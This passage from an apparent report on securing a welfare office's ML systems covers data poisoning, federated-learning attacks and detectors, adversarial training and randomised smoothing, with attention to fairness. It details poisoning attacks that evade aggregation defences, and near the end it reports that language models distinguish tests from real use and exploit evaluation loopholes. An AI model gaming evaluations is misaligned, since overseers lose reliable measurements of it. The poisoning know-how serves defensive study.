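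Finally, the office should keep dated copies of its datasets, training code and models where the people who update them cannot alter them. These copies let the office recover from poisoning, though they do not prevent it. One recent backup is not enough, because it may have been made after the poisoning began. The copies also hold medical and financial details that the office may have to delete. Deleting a record changes the dataset's hash, so the office would need to log the deletion and sign the new version.

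### Voting with a guarantee

Unlike these measures, the training method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) lets the office determine how much poisoned data its fraud model would withstand. The method divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on the prediction.

Suppose the office divides 10,200 past cases among 51 models, so that each is trained on about 200. On a new claim, 36 models vote to leave the claimant alone and 15 vote to investigate. An attacker who adds one false record affects only the model that receives it, so at most one vote changes. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two. After ten changes the vote is 26 to 25 and the decision stands, but an eleventh could reverse it. The decision can therefore withstand ten added or deleted records, which is half the lead of 21, rounded down. It can withstand only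 five altered records, because altering a record amounts to deleting one and adding another, possibly in different parts.

The guarantee holds only if a record's own content determines which part it joins. Otherwise one false record could push others into different parts and affect many models. A claim that splits the models 26 to 25 has no protection. The guarantee also covers each vote separately, so if the office ranked claims by their votes and investigated the top 2,000, poison that changed the votes on other claims could still move a given claim across the cut-off.

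The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi tested it on 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). "Changes tolerated" is the largest number of changes at which the system was still guaranteed to classify at least half of the test images correctly.

| Images | What the attacker can do | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without an attack |
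|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | Add or delete images | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Digits | Add or delete images | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| Photographs | Add or delete images | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| Photographs | Add or delete images | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| Photographs | Change labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.89% |
| Photographs | Change labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% |

On the photographs, using 250 models instead of 50 reduced both accuracy and protection. Each of the 250 models learned from only about 200 photographs and was right 35% of the time, so the models often disagreed and the winning answer led by few votes.

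The last two rows show a variant that defends against attackers who can change only the labels, the answers from which the model learns. In this variant, every model can learn from all the images, and only the labels are divided among the models. The prejudiced investigator is this kind of attacker if she falsifies outcomes but changes nothing else in the file. The variant might therefore suit the welfare office, although results on photographs cannot show how well it would work on benefit claims.

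According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models that were not trained on poisoned data. But even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand only half as many changes to the training data as there are models. A guarantee against 250 added documents would therefore require at least 500 models, which is feasible for a small fraud-detection model but hardly for a large language model.

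*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantee somewhat by using each record in several models in a planned way. A much larger improvement may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproven conjecture, that voting is already close to the best possible defence if the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

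### When protection removes minority groups' data

A filter that removes unusual records can also remove the records of honest people whose lives differ from the majority's. Suppose 400 of the office's 10,200 past cases come from a small community in which several generations often share an address. A filter removes the 510 most unusual cases, 5% of the total. If 390 of these come from the majority and 120 from the community, the filter has removed 4% of the majority's cases and 30% of the community's.

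The filter could also bias the model, which could be worse than a loss of accuracy. If 40 of the community's 400 cases were fraudulent and all 120 removed cases were honest, the community's fraud rate in the training data would rise from 10% to 14%. Solans and colleagues produced this kind of bias deliberately by poisoning.

Experiments also suggest that standard filters do not reliably protect fairness. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) tested two of them on models trained to treat groups equally and found that accuracy or fairness still fell clearly under attack. It proposes removing suspicious records from one combination of subgroup and outcome at a time, retraining the model and checking the result on clean data. This shows which combination contains the most poisoned records and avoids removing too many legitimate ones.

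The simplest check is to count removals by group and by outcome before training. The office should not force the rates to be equal, because an attacker may have poisoned only one group's records. A removal rate of 30% against 4% is a reason to set those 120 cases aside and compare them with the original documents before deleting any.

The trusted test cases also need checking. A random sample of 500 claims would include only about 20 from the community, so a single error would change the measured accuracy for that group by five percentage points. The office would have to add more of the community's claims to the test. Voting needs a similar check, because dividing the community's 400 cases among 51 models leaves each model with about eight.

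All of these checks require the office to know who belongs to which group. It already records country of birth for its fairness check, but membership of a small community may be more sensitive and easier to misuse. The equality officer could hold that information separately and give the engineers only the removal rates.

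## Detecting poisoned contributions when many parties train one model

Provenance records, filters and trusted test cases work best when one organisation holds all the training data and can inspect it. But privacy law may stop hospitals from pooling patient files, and a security company's customers may not want to hand over a log of everything their staff do. In federated training, each participant instead trains a local model on its own data and sends only that model to a coordinator, which combines the local models into a global model and sends it back to everyone. Because the data stay with the participants, the coordinator cannot check the records behind a contribution, and one participant with a poisoned local model can harm everyone who relies on the global one.

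SHERPA's main experiment tested defences against this kind of poisoning. Marchal and colleagues worked with an experimental intrusion detector that thousands of computers train together, and followed four steps:

1. Analyse the threats to the model and its training.
2. Build attacks that carry out those threats, and study them.
3. Find measurable features that separate honest local models from the ones these attacks produce.
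4. Build a detector from those features and test it.

The team needed the second step because they had plenty of unpoisoned local models but none from a real poisoning attack, and had to make their own poisoned examples.

### How the intrusion detector scores program launches

Programs constantly start other programs. When a browser starts a PDF reader, for example, the browser is the parent and the reader is the child. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) explain in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* that the most reliable sign of an intrusion is a common parent starting a common child that it hardly ever starts. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word almost never starts the command prompt. When it does, someone may well have opened a malicious attachment. A launch that involves a rare program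 is weaker evidence, because harmless installers and updates run rare programs too.

The detector gives each pair a score. It divides the frequency of the pair by the frequency it would have if parents and children combined at random:

score = (pair ÷ total) ÷ [(parent ÷ total) × (child ÷ total)]

Suppose the computers record 1,000,000 launches. One program is the parent in 10,000 of them (1%) and another is the child in 20,000 (2%). If programs were paired at random, these two would appear together in 2% of 1% of all launches, or 200. If the pair occurred only twice, its score is 2 ÷ 200, or 0.01. A score of 1 means the pair is as common as expected by chance, and the closer the score is to zero, the more suspicious the launch.

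The formula is also why installers rarely cause alarm. If an installer runs twice and both times starts a helper program that nothing else uses, it scores 500,000. SHERPA's version adds small constants to the counts to dampen such extreme values.

The global model then sorts launches into ten categories by score. Category 1 holds the most ordinary 90%, category 2 the next 9%, and each later category is about a tenth the size of the one before, so category 6 holds about nine launches in a million.

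Each computer's local model is a table that counts the pairs from that computer. The coordinator regularly adds up the tables, recalculates the scores and moves the boundaries between categories. The tables contain no documents or messages, but they reveal which programs someone uses.

### What the attacks do

The attacker plans an intrusion that involves a suspicious launch and wants the next global model to treat that launch as ordinary. He controls one or more of the participating computers and can see the current global model, but not what the other computers will send next.

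The attack that Marchal and colleagues call "targeted" inflates the count of the planned pair. In the example above, raising the count from 2 to about 200 would bring the score close to 1. Their "unrelated" attack leaves the planned pair alone and adds many other rare combinations, so the planned launch no longer stands out. A third attack used negative counts, and the coordinator can defeat it by rejecting any table that contains an impossible number.

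Kirichenko and colleagues tried these attacks on a network of 247 computers that recorded 22.5 million launches in a day. An attacker who controlled only one computer could poison the global model. Launch counts also varied widely among the honest computers, averaging about 91,000 but reaching 5.6 million on one, a quarter of the total, so a few thousand false launches are hard to notice.

### Limiting each contributor's influence

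A coordinator can try to combine the contributions in a way that no single participant can dominate. This approach is called robust aggregation, and Marchal and colleagues tested three forms of it:

- The median replaces the sum of the counts with one based on the middle value. The median of 2, 8 and 14 is 8, and it would still be 8 if the 14 became 14 million.
- The trimmed mean leaves out the largest counts for each pair before combining the rest. The team tried leaving out 10%, 30% and 50%.
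- Weight normalisation turns each computer's counts into shares that add up to 1, so a busy computer carries no more weight than a quiet one. The team combined it with 10% trimming.

They used 3,149 local models that computers had sent on 16 September 2020, and chose five rare pairs as targets. Between one and five honest computers had reported each pair, and all five pairs were in category 6 or 7 before the attack. The team then ran the targeted attack from one, five and ten computers, aiming to move the pairs to category 1. In the table, a pair is "still suspicious" if it stayed in category 4 or higher.

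| Method | Still suspicious, 1 attacker | Still suspicious, 5 attackers | Still suspicious, 10 attackers | Average change in category with no attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple sum | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Median | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.92 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | not reported | not reported |
| Trimmed mean, 30% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | not reported | 0.96 |
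| Trimmed mean, 50% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.13 |
| Weight normalisation | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | not reported | 0.75 |

The median failed because most pairs occurred on fewer than ten of the 3,149 computers. A median over all the computers would be zero for those pairs, so the calculation has to use only the computers that reported the pair. Suppose three honest computers report counts of 2, 8 and 14. If one attacker reports 10,000, the median rises only from 8 to 11, but if four attackers do so, it rises to 10,000. The other 3,142 computers are honest, but they don't affect the median because they have no count for this pair.

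Five attackers therefore made up only 0.16% of the computers but usually a majority of those that reported the target. They failed only with Microsoft Teams starting Outlook, a pair that five honest computers had reported, and ten attackers succeeded there too. This weakness extends beyond the five pairs the team chose, because an attacker who wants to fool an anomaly detector will nearly always aim at a rare event.

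The unrelated attack worked even from a single computer. Taking the median didn't filter out the many false pairs that appeared in no other table, because the median of one number is that number. The attack moved most of the five targets from category 6 to category 4 when the tables were combined with a simple sum, and all five ended up in category 4 when the median was used.

Robust aggregation also did damage when nobody was attacking, as the last column of the table shows. The column gives the average number of categories by which each method moved a pair relative to the simple sum, counting only pairs that either method placed in category 1 or 2. With the median or 50% trimming, some pairs moved by as many as five categories. A pair that drops from category 6 to category 1 becomes invisible to the detector, which is what an attacker wants.

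This damage arises because the data are non-i.i.d. One computer may launch a pair thousands of times in a day, while another may launch it only once. If every computer launched much the same programs equally often, the median and the mean would nearly agree, and the coordinator could swap one for the other with little damage.

Kirichenko and colleagues recommended weight normalisation on 6 October 2020, before they had tested it. The full study, dated 30 October, found that it can make poisoning easier, because it shrinks the contributions of busy honest computers as well as the attacker's. The detailed results are mixed, however. In the tests with one attacker, weight normalisation lowered the count that the poisoned pair needed in three of five cases, compared with the simple sum, and raised it in the other two.

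### Removing suspicious contributions

The coordinator can look for poisoned contributions and discard them before adding up the rest, instead of softening every contribution. Marchal and colleagues compared an existing method, AUROR, with their own, EE-detection, using the same 18 features for both.

The features describe how much of a computer's activity is unusual. For each category from 2 to 10, one feature is the share of the computer's launches that fall into the category, and another is the share that belong to the most frequent pair in it. The unrelated attack mainly raises the category's share, while the targeted attack mainly raises the share of the most frequent pair. In a trial with 500 honest local models, a fairly discreet targeted attack on a category 6 pair raised the share of the most frequent pair in that category from about 0.00001 to between 0.01 and 0.1 and left most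 of the other features unchanged.

For each feature, AUROR groups participants with similar values into two clusters. It treats the smaller cluster as suspicious, on the assumption that most participants are honest. The team discarded any local model that landed in the smaller cluster for at least four of the 18 features. In its original tests, on handwritten digits and traffic signs, AUROR found every malicious participant when they made up 10% to 30% of the total. But it always forms two clusters, so when there are few attackers or none, the smaller cluster consists mostly of honest participants.

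EE stands for elliptic envelope. With only two features, each honest local model would be a point on a chart, and the method would draw an ellipse around most of the points. With 18 features, the ellipse has 18 dimensions. The coordinator discards any new local model that falls outside it. A setting called contamination determines what share of the training models the method may leave outside when it draws the ellipse. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces that share from about 5% to about 0.1%. This makes the ellipse looser, so fewer honest models fall outside, but a poisoned one is more likely to fall inside.

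The team fitted the ellipse to 18,291 local models from the week of 7 to 13 September. For each target pair, they then hid 1,000 poisoned models among the 3,149. The ranges below cover the five target pairs.

| Attack | EE-detection setting | EE-detection: attacks caught | EE-detection: precision | AUROR: attacks caught | AUROR: precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Targeted | 0.05 | 100% | 85–87% | 87–100% | 68–72% |
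| Unrelated | 0.001 | 100% | 99.7–99.9% | 66–96% | 62–72% |

EE-detection was also far better at finding attacks spread over many computers. When the team divided the targeted attack among 50 computers, EE-detection found 249 of the 250 poisoned models across the five pairs, while AUROR found 114. The one that EE-detection missed would have done little harm, since it carried only 2% of the false launches that the attack needed (Patel, 2021, *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*).

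Discarding honest contributions changed the global model much less than robust aggregation did. Of the day's 3,149 unpoisoned models, EE-detection flagged 241 and AUROR flagged 568. The average change in category was only 0.14 for EE-detection and 0.26 for AUROR, because the remaining computers supplied enough launches to keep most scores about the same.

The team then ran EE-detection on a larger network from 5 July to 5 October 2020, with the setting at 0.001. They had fitted the ellipse to more than 250,000 local models from June and did not refit it. Each day, the detector discarded between 20 and 80 of more than 40,000 local models. The discarded models held between 0.02% and 0.15% of all launches. The number discarded fluctuated more in July and early August, probably because of holidays, but did not drift upwards. This stability matters for cost and also for security, because someone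 who wants to poison the detector itself has far fewer chances if the operator refits it twice a year instead of every night.

### How the rarity of attacks changes precision

The precision of 85% to 87% comes from a test in which almost a third of the contributions were poisoned. Precision falls when attacks are rarer, so an analyst could trust a smaller share of the alarms.

In the test, EE-detection caught all 1,000 poisoned models. Its precision was 86%, so it also flagged about 163 of the 2,149 honest ones (1,000 ÷ 1,163 = 0.86). Over the week of 14 to 20 September, the detector wrongly flagged 6.1% of honest models at the setting of 0.05. If only one of the 3,149 models were poisoned, that rate would produce 192 false alarms among the 3,148 honest models. Even if the detector caught the poisoned model, only one alarm in 193 would be correct, a precision of 0.5%.

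| Situation | Poisoned models | Honest models | False alarms | Highest possible precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SHERPA's targeted test, setting 0.05 | 1,000 | 2,149 | about 163 | 86% |
| One attacker, setting 0.05 | 1 | 3,148 | about 192 | 0.5% |
| One attacker, setting 0.001 | 1 | 3,148 | about 3 | 24% |
| One attacker in the three-month run, setting 0.001 | 1 | about 40,000 | about 40 | 2.4% |

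At the setting of 0.001, the false positive rate was 0.1%, which gives about three false alarms and a precision of at most 24%. On the larger network, the same rate produces about 40 false alarms a day, so a single attacker would be one of 41 flagged computers. If there were fifty attackers and the detector caught them all, precision would rise to about 56%. Precision differs across these cases because of the size of the network and the number of attackers, while the quality of the detector stays the same.

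Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what the coordinator does about a flagged contribution. Leaving it out for a day hardly changes the global model, so 192 false alarms are tolerable. But if the coordinator suspends the customer or reports a suspected crime, it wrongs 192 customers for every attacker found. SHERPA's advice to consider a team of analysts applies far more to this second case.

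### Weak points in the evidence

SHERPA's best results come from different detector settings. A setting of 0.05 caught every targeted attack in the September test, but it also flags 6.1% of honest models. The three-month run had very few false alarms at a setting of 0.001, which was not tested against the targeted attack in September.

A smaller test from April 2020 partly fills the gap. The team applied nine attacks to 500 honest models, producing 4,500 poisoned ones. At a setting of 0.001, the detector found 4,477 of these and wrongly flagged one honest model. That is a very good result, but 23 poisoned models escaped, and Marchal and colleagues argue that an attacker who can choose which local model to poison needs only one to escape. A setting of 0.01 caught all 4,500 and wrongly flagged three honest models, so it may be the better compromise. With a single attacker among 3,149, though,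 that false positive rate of 0.6% would again reduce precision to about 5%.

The three-month run provides evidence only about false alarms. The team carried out no test attacks during it and assumed that no real attacks occurred. They made the same assumption about the June data. If a poisoner had already been active then, the detector would have learned to classify some of the poison as normal.

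A more serious gap is that Marchal and colleagues report no adaptive attack on EE-detection. They chose the features after studying the two attacks, so the tests measured how well the detector handles the attacks they built it to catch. An attacker who knew the 18 features would look for poison that barely changes them. Dividing an attack among 50 computers partly does this, but those attackers still aimed for category 1, the most ambitious goal, and took no account of the detector. The 100% detection rate should therefore be read as applying to attackers who do not know about the defence.

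AUROR's reported false positive rate is hard to explain. Marchal and colleagues give it as 0.3% on the 18,736 local models from the week of 14 to 20 September, which would be about 56 models. But they also state that AUROR flagged 568 of the 3,149 models from 16 September, which is 3% of the whole week's models. The 0.3% may be a misprint, or AUROR, which forms new clusters from each set of models it receives, may have divided the whole week differently from the single day. The precision figures for the targeted tests fit the higher rate, since they imply that AUROR wrongly flagged about 18% of honest models, the same share as 568 out of 3,149. An operator who chose AUROR for its 0.3% rate could therefore see many more false positives than expected.

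### Honest contributors who look like attackers

Most of the local models that EE-detection discarded during the three months came from computers that it flagged only once. But it flagged a few dozen computers between 10 and 45 times each. The team examined 20 of these:

| What the computer was doing | Number |
|---|---:|
| Server running repeated maintenance tasks | 5 |
| Running rare but harmless software that launches many programs | 4 |
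| Had only just joined, so no usual pattern yet | 3 |
| Installing, updating or repairing software | 3 |
| Undergoing an authorised security test | 2 |
| Analysing malware or doing similar specialist work | 1 |
| Malfunctioning | 1 |
| Nothing unusual | 1 |

None of the 20 was an attacker, but Marchal and colleagues argue that discarding some of these contributions was still useful. People ran malicious programs for good reasons in the security tests and the malware analysis, but the global model should not learn to accept those programs. The team also sees a benefit in leaving out the servers and the rare software, because a model trained on fewer rare launches is stricter and may catch more intrusions. They accept that the excluded computers may then get occasional false alarms.

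That is a reasonable tradeoff for servers, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but it would be much worse if the contributors represented people. For example, 60 local benefits offices might train a fraud model together, and one might serve a town with many households like those in the small community described earlier, where several generations share an address. If the detector discards that office's local model every month, the global model learns almost nothing about such households and may select them for investigation more often, which can stop their payments.

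Marchal and colleagues suggest explicitly exempting known unusual contributors or training a separate global model for them. Both are easier with servers than with people. An exempt office would be an attractive target for attackers because nobody would check what it sends. A separate model for one community would have little data to learn from, and the community might reasonably object to separate treatment.

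Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*, tried to make the detector fairer. They divided three datasets among simulated participants. Most participants held only majority records, while a sizeable minority held records of Black people, of athletes from a group of mainly South and South-East Asian countries, or of divorced bank customers, depending on the dataset. One participant in each dataset was an attacker who had falsified labels. The standard check measured how far each contribution was from the average and rejected those with unusual distances.

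The alternatives look for groups among the outliers. Several unusual contributions that resemble one another probably come from a minority, whereas one that resembles no other is more likely to be poisoned. In one method, participants declare characteristics such as ethnicity or gender, and the coordinator compares each contribution only with those of similar participants. The other two methods find the groups without these declarations. One fits a Gaussian mixture (several overlapping bell curves) to the contributions, and the other uses density clustering to find regions where many contributions lie close together.

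The table shows how many honest minority contributions each method rejected over 100 rounds of training. The percentages are calculated on the assumption that every participant contributed once per round.

| Dataset and number of minority participants | Distance from average | Declared characteristics | Gaussian mixture | Density clustering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income, 19 | 183 (9.6%) | 102 (5.4%) | 131 (6.9%) | 126 (6.6%) |
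| Athletes, 29 | 385 (13.3%) | 213 (7.3%) | 227 (7.8%) | 234 (8.1%) |
| Bank customers, 19 | 271 (14.3%) | 158 (8.3%) | 172 (9.1%) | 164 (8.6%) |

In these experiments, using declared characteristics reduced wrongful rejections by 42% to 45%. When participants were in groups of at least three, the gap in wrongful rejections between minority and majority participants also narrowed in eight of nine comparisons. The global model became more accurate for both minority and majority participants.

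Relying on participants to declare their characteristics reduces their privacy. Singh and colleagues mention sexual orientation among the characteristics that participants might announce to one another, and people often join federated training because they do not want to disclose such things. An attacker could also lie about belonging to a minority. The other two methods avoid the disclosure and achieve most of the improvement. For the bank customers, density clustering rejected only six more honest contributions than the method that relies on declarations, so a coordinator would need a strong reason to demand sensitive information.

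Even the best method rejected at least one in 20 honest minority contributions, and precision remained low. The attacker in the income data contributed at most 100 times. Even if the distance check had caught all of those contributions, its 183 wrongful rejections of minority participants would have limited its precision to 35%. With declared characteristics, the limit would be 50%. The experiments also covered only falsified labels from a single attacker. A few attackers working together could form a small group of their own, and these methods use such groups to identify whom to spare. Singh and colleagues recognise this danger and advise choosing groups large enough to make collusion unlikely, but in their tests a minimum group size of five gave lower accuracy than a minimum of three.

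### Later work on uneven data

Researchers have since found the same difficulty in other settings. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) describe how, when participants' data differ, defences reject honest outliers and at the same time let carefully made poison through. *GuardFed* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the assumption that honest contributions resemble one another, and adds that attackers who adapt to the defence make it worse. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) concludes that severely non-i.i.d. data can substantially weaken models protected by robust aggregation. It recommends testing with uneven data and poisoning together, because a method that handles each alone may fail when both are present.

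In a newer group of defences, which *GuardFed* describes as more resilient, the coordinator judges each contribution by testing how well the local model performs on data the coordinator has collected itself. These defences depend heavily on what those data contain. If the 60 benefits offices tested contributions only on typical households, the local model from the town with shared addresses would perform badly and look like sabotage.

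The coordinator can also try to identify malicious participants after training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that a method for detecting them during training was often inaccurate on non-i.i.d. data. Its own tracing method wrongly accused no honest participants in any of the attacks on a set of small photographs, while a variant wrongly accused more than 10% of them, at least eight participants. Tracing requires the coordinator to store intermediate versions of the model, and it cannot undo decisions the poisoned model has already made.

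*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a method that reassesses participants in every round of training, because permanent removal could shut out honest ones. This limits the harm from an occasional mistake, but it does not help a participant whose data are always unusual. The benefits offices could agree that after, for example, three exclusions in a year, two officials from other offices would compare a sample of the excluded office's cases with the original documents. If the cases were genuine, the coordinator would have to include the office's contribution and change the detector.

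## Keeping decisions reliable when inputs are manipulated

An attacker can still fool a model trained on clean data by altering its inputs, which is called evasion. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by how well they withstand attacks, lists a standard model that correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs that Levine and Feizi also used. If an attacker may change every colour value by up to about 3% of its range, the model's accuracy falls to zero. People would hardly notice most of these changes.

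The welfare office can place filters around a model to catch altered inputs, and developers can also make the model itself less likely to err on them. The two best-studied methods for this are adversarial training and randomised smoothing.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training consists of one problem inside another. For each training example, a program looks for the allowed change that does the most damage to the model's answer. It then adjusts the model to answer correctly in spite of that change. It keeps repeating both steps, because each adjustment can create new weak points. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

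min(θ) E[ max(δ ∈ S) L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, δ the change and S the set of allowed changes. The model is f, with parameters θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and E is the average over all examples. The program chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every example.

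For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. There are too many to try them all, so the training program approximates the worst one. It starts with a small random change, then repeatedly works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, takes a small step in that direction and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues took ten such steps per image, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

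Adversarial training gives no assurance about changes outside S. The masks and deepfakes used against Gov.br altered faces far more than a limit of 8 would allow. F-Secure warned SHERPA that adversarial training protects only against the simplest attacks. Later models have done better than that against strong attacks within the limit, but the warning still applies to changes beyond it.

S can also be too broad if it includes changes that should affect the decision, because a model that withstands a change has learned to ignore it. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the images their attack produced no longer fitted the original label, even though every change was within the usual limit. People misclassified those images too. The same mistake could do real harm in the office's fraud model, where S has to be defined field by field.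 S might reasonably include a small difference in reported income, but it should not include an extra child, because the child may be the honest explanation for a larger claim and the model would learn to disregard it.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a system will resist manipulation, since a better attack may find a harmful change that training missed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to obtain such a proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A program makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the change can affect only a limited share of the answers.

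The size of change that the answer is certain to withstand is the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

The noise level is σ. The most common answer wins a share pA of the votes, and the runner-up wins pB. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

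R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The radius limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who stays below 0.64 could change one value by almost two-thirds of its range, or 100 values by about 6% each, without changing the winning answer.

A prediction that is guaranteed not to change under small changes to the input is not necessarily correct. If a face matcher wrongly accepts an impostor, a large guaranteed radius only means that it does so consistently. The guarantee also does not cover larger changes, such as a mask.

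The program also has to estimate pA from a sample and allow for sampling error. With 99.9% confidence, it can certify a radius of about 0.63 if 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, but only 0.38 if 90 of 100 do. When the vote is too close, the program abstains, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to force an abstention. At the welfare office's login page, this could keep the rightful owner out of the account.

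More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, choosing the best noise level for each radius. "Certified accuracy" is the share of images the model classified correctly with at least that radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
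| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. A plain prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds but gave no radius, and the program abstained on 12% of images. Hardware has improved since 2019, but an operator would still be more likely to certify a sample of images before launch than every selfie at login.

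### What robustness costs

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model still gets right after an attack. RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the result if a researcher finds a more effective attack on a particular model. These were some of its results in April 2026, all for changes of up to 8 per colour value. The last row is from its ranking on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories instead of ten.

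| Model | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Mixture of standard and robust networks (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Top-ranked model, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Top-ranked model (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

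The loss of accuracy on unmanipulated inputs has fallen from more than seven percentage points to about one, and the mixture of networks avoids it. These figures are only roughly comparable because the models differ in size and training data. Much of the burden is now computing. The top-ranked model learned from 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, close to their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. No model had overtaken theirs on RobustBench by April 2026, but this public ranking includes only submitted models.

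Some defences look stronger than they are. F-Secure describes gradient masking, which hides the information an attacker uses to find harmful changes to an input, and notes that it does not make a model resistant in general. The robust accuracy of one model on RobustBench fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers tried a different attack, and that of another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A robust accuracy figure is therefore an upper limit, and an adaptive attack may lower it.

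The welfare office should not expect its face matcher to reach 74%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) observed that most research on adversarial training had used small models and low-resolution images. The office would have to measure robustness on the kind of images it uses.

### Language models and safety training

These methods are much harder to apply to the language model that summarises case files. Limiting how much each colour value in a photograph can change roughly matches what people fail to notice, but text has no such scale. Changing "she can work" to "she cannot work" adds three letters and reverses the meaning, while a doctor could reword an entire letter without changing what it says. A limit on the number of altered letters would allow the reversal and forbid the rewording, which is the opposite of what the office needs. Prompt injection can also add whole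 paragraphs, so the office has to contain it mainly by restricting what the model can access.

Voting on noisy copies is also hard to apply to summaries. If the office deleted random words from 100 copies of a file, the model might write 100 different summaries, with no majority. Voting would be more practical for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the file contains medical evidence, though deleting the wrong word could change the true answer. Cost is another obstacle. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several researchers who doubt that making large general-purpose models robust is practical, or even possible.

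Developers rely heavily on safety training instead. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further on harmful or manipulative requests paired with acceptable answers. They may also have people or other models rate its answers, then adjust its parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Some of the training examples can be known attacks, which makes the method resemble adversarial training. But developers use only the attacks that they or their programs have found, and cannot search for the worst change in a defined set. Safety training can therefore make a model more likely to refuse requests like those it learned from, but it does not guarantee that the model will refuse every variation within a given radius of a request.

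Recent evidence gives reasons not to rely on it alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after testing had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These companies evidently did not find the models' behaviour in tests reassuring enough.

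Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. A model might therefore refuse a manipulative request more reliably in a test than in daily work. Neither finding shows how often safety training fails. A supplier that advertises a 99% refusal rate should have to explain which attacks it tried and whether their designers knew how the model had been trained.

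Safety training can also harm claimants when nobody is attacking the system. A model that has learned to avoid violent material might leave domestic abuse out of its summary of a medical letter, even if the abuse is the reason for the claim. Before using the model, the office could have officials compare summaries of such files with the originals and count the omissions.

### Why some classes and groups are less protected

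Average robust accuracy can hide very large differences between classes. For *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The table shows two of the classes that an ordinary model classified least accurately and two of those it classified most accurately. After ordinary training, robust accuracy was zero for every class.

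| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on cat images by 23.5 points and raised robust accuracy by only 17.3 points. On car images, clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points and robust accuracy rose by 65.7. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with another model design, another set of images and randomised smoothing, so the problem is not limited to one version of adversarial training.

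Their explanation considers two classes, one more varied than the other. An attacker pushes each example towards the boundary between them, so the classes appear closer together during adversarial training. The boundary with the lowest average error then moves into the more varied class, and the model misclassifies more of that class's members.

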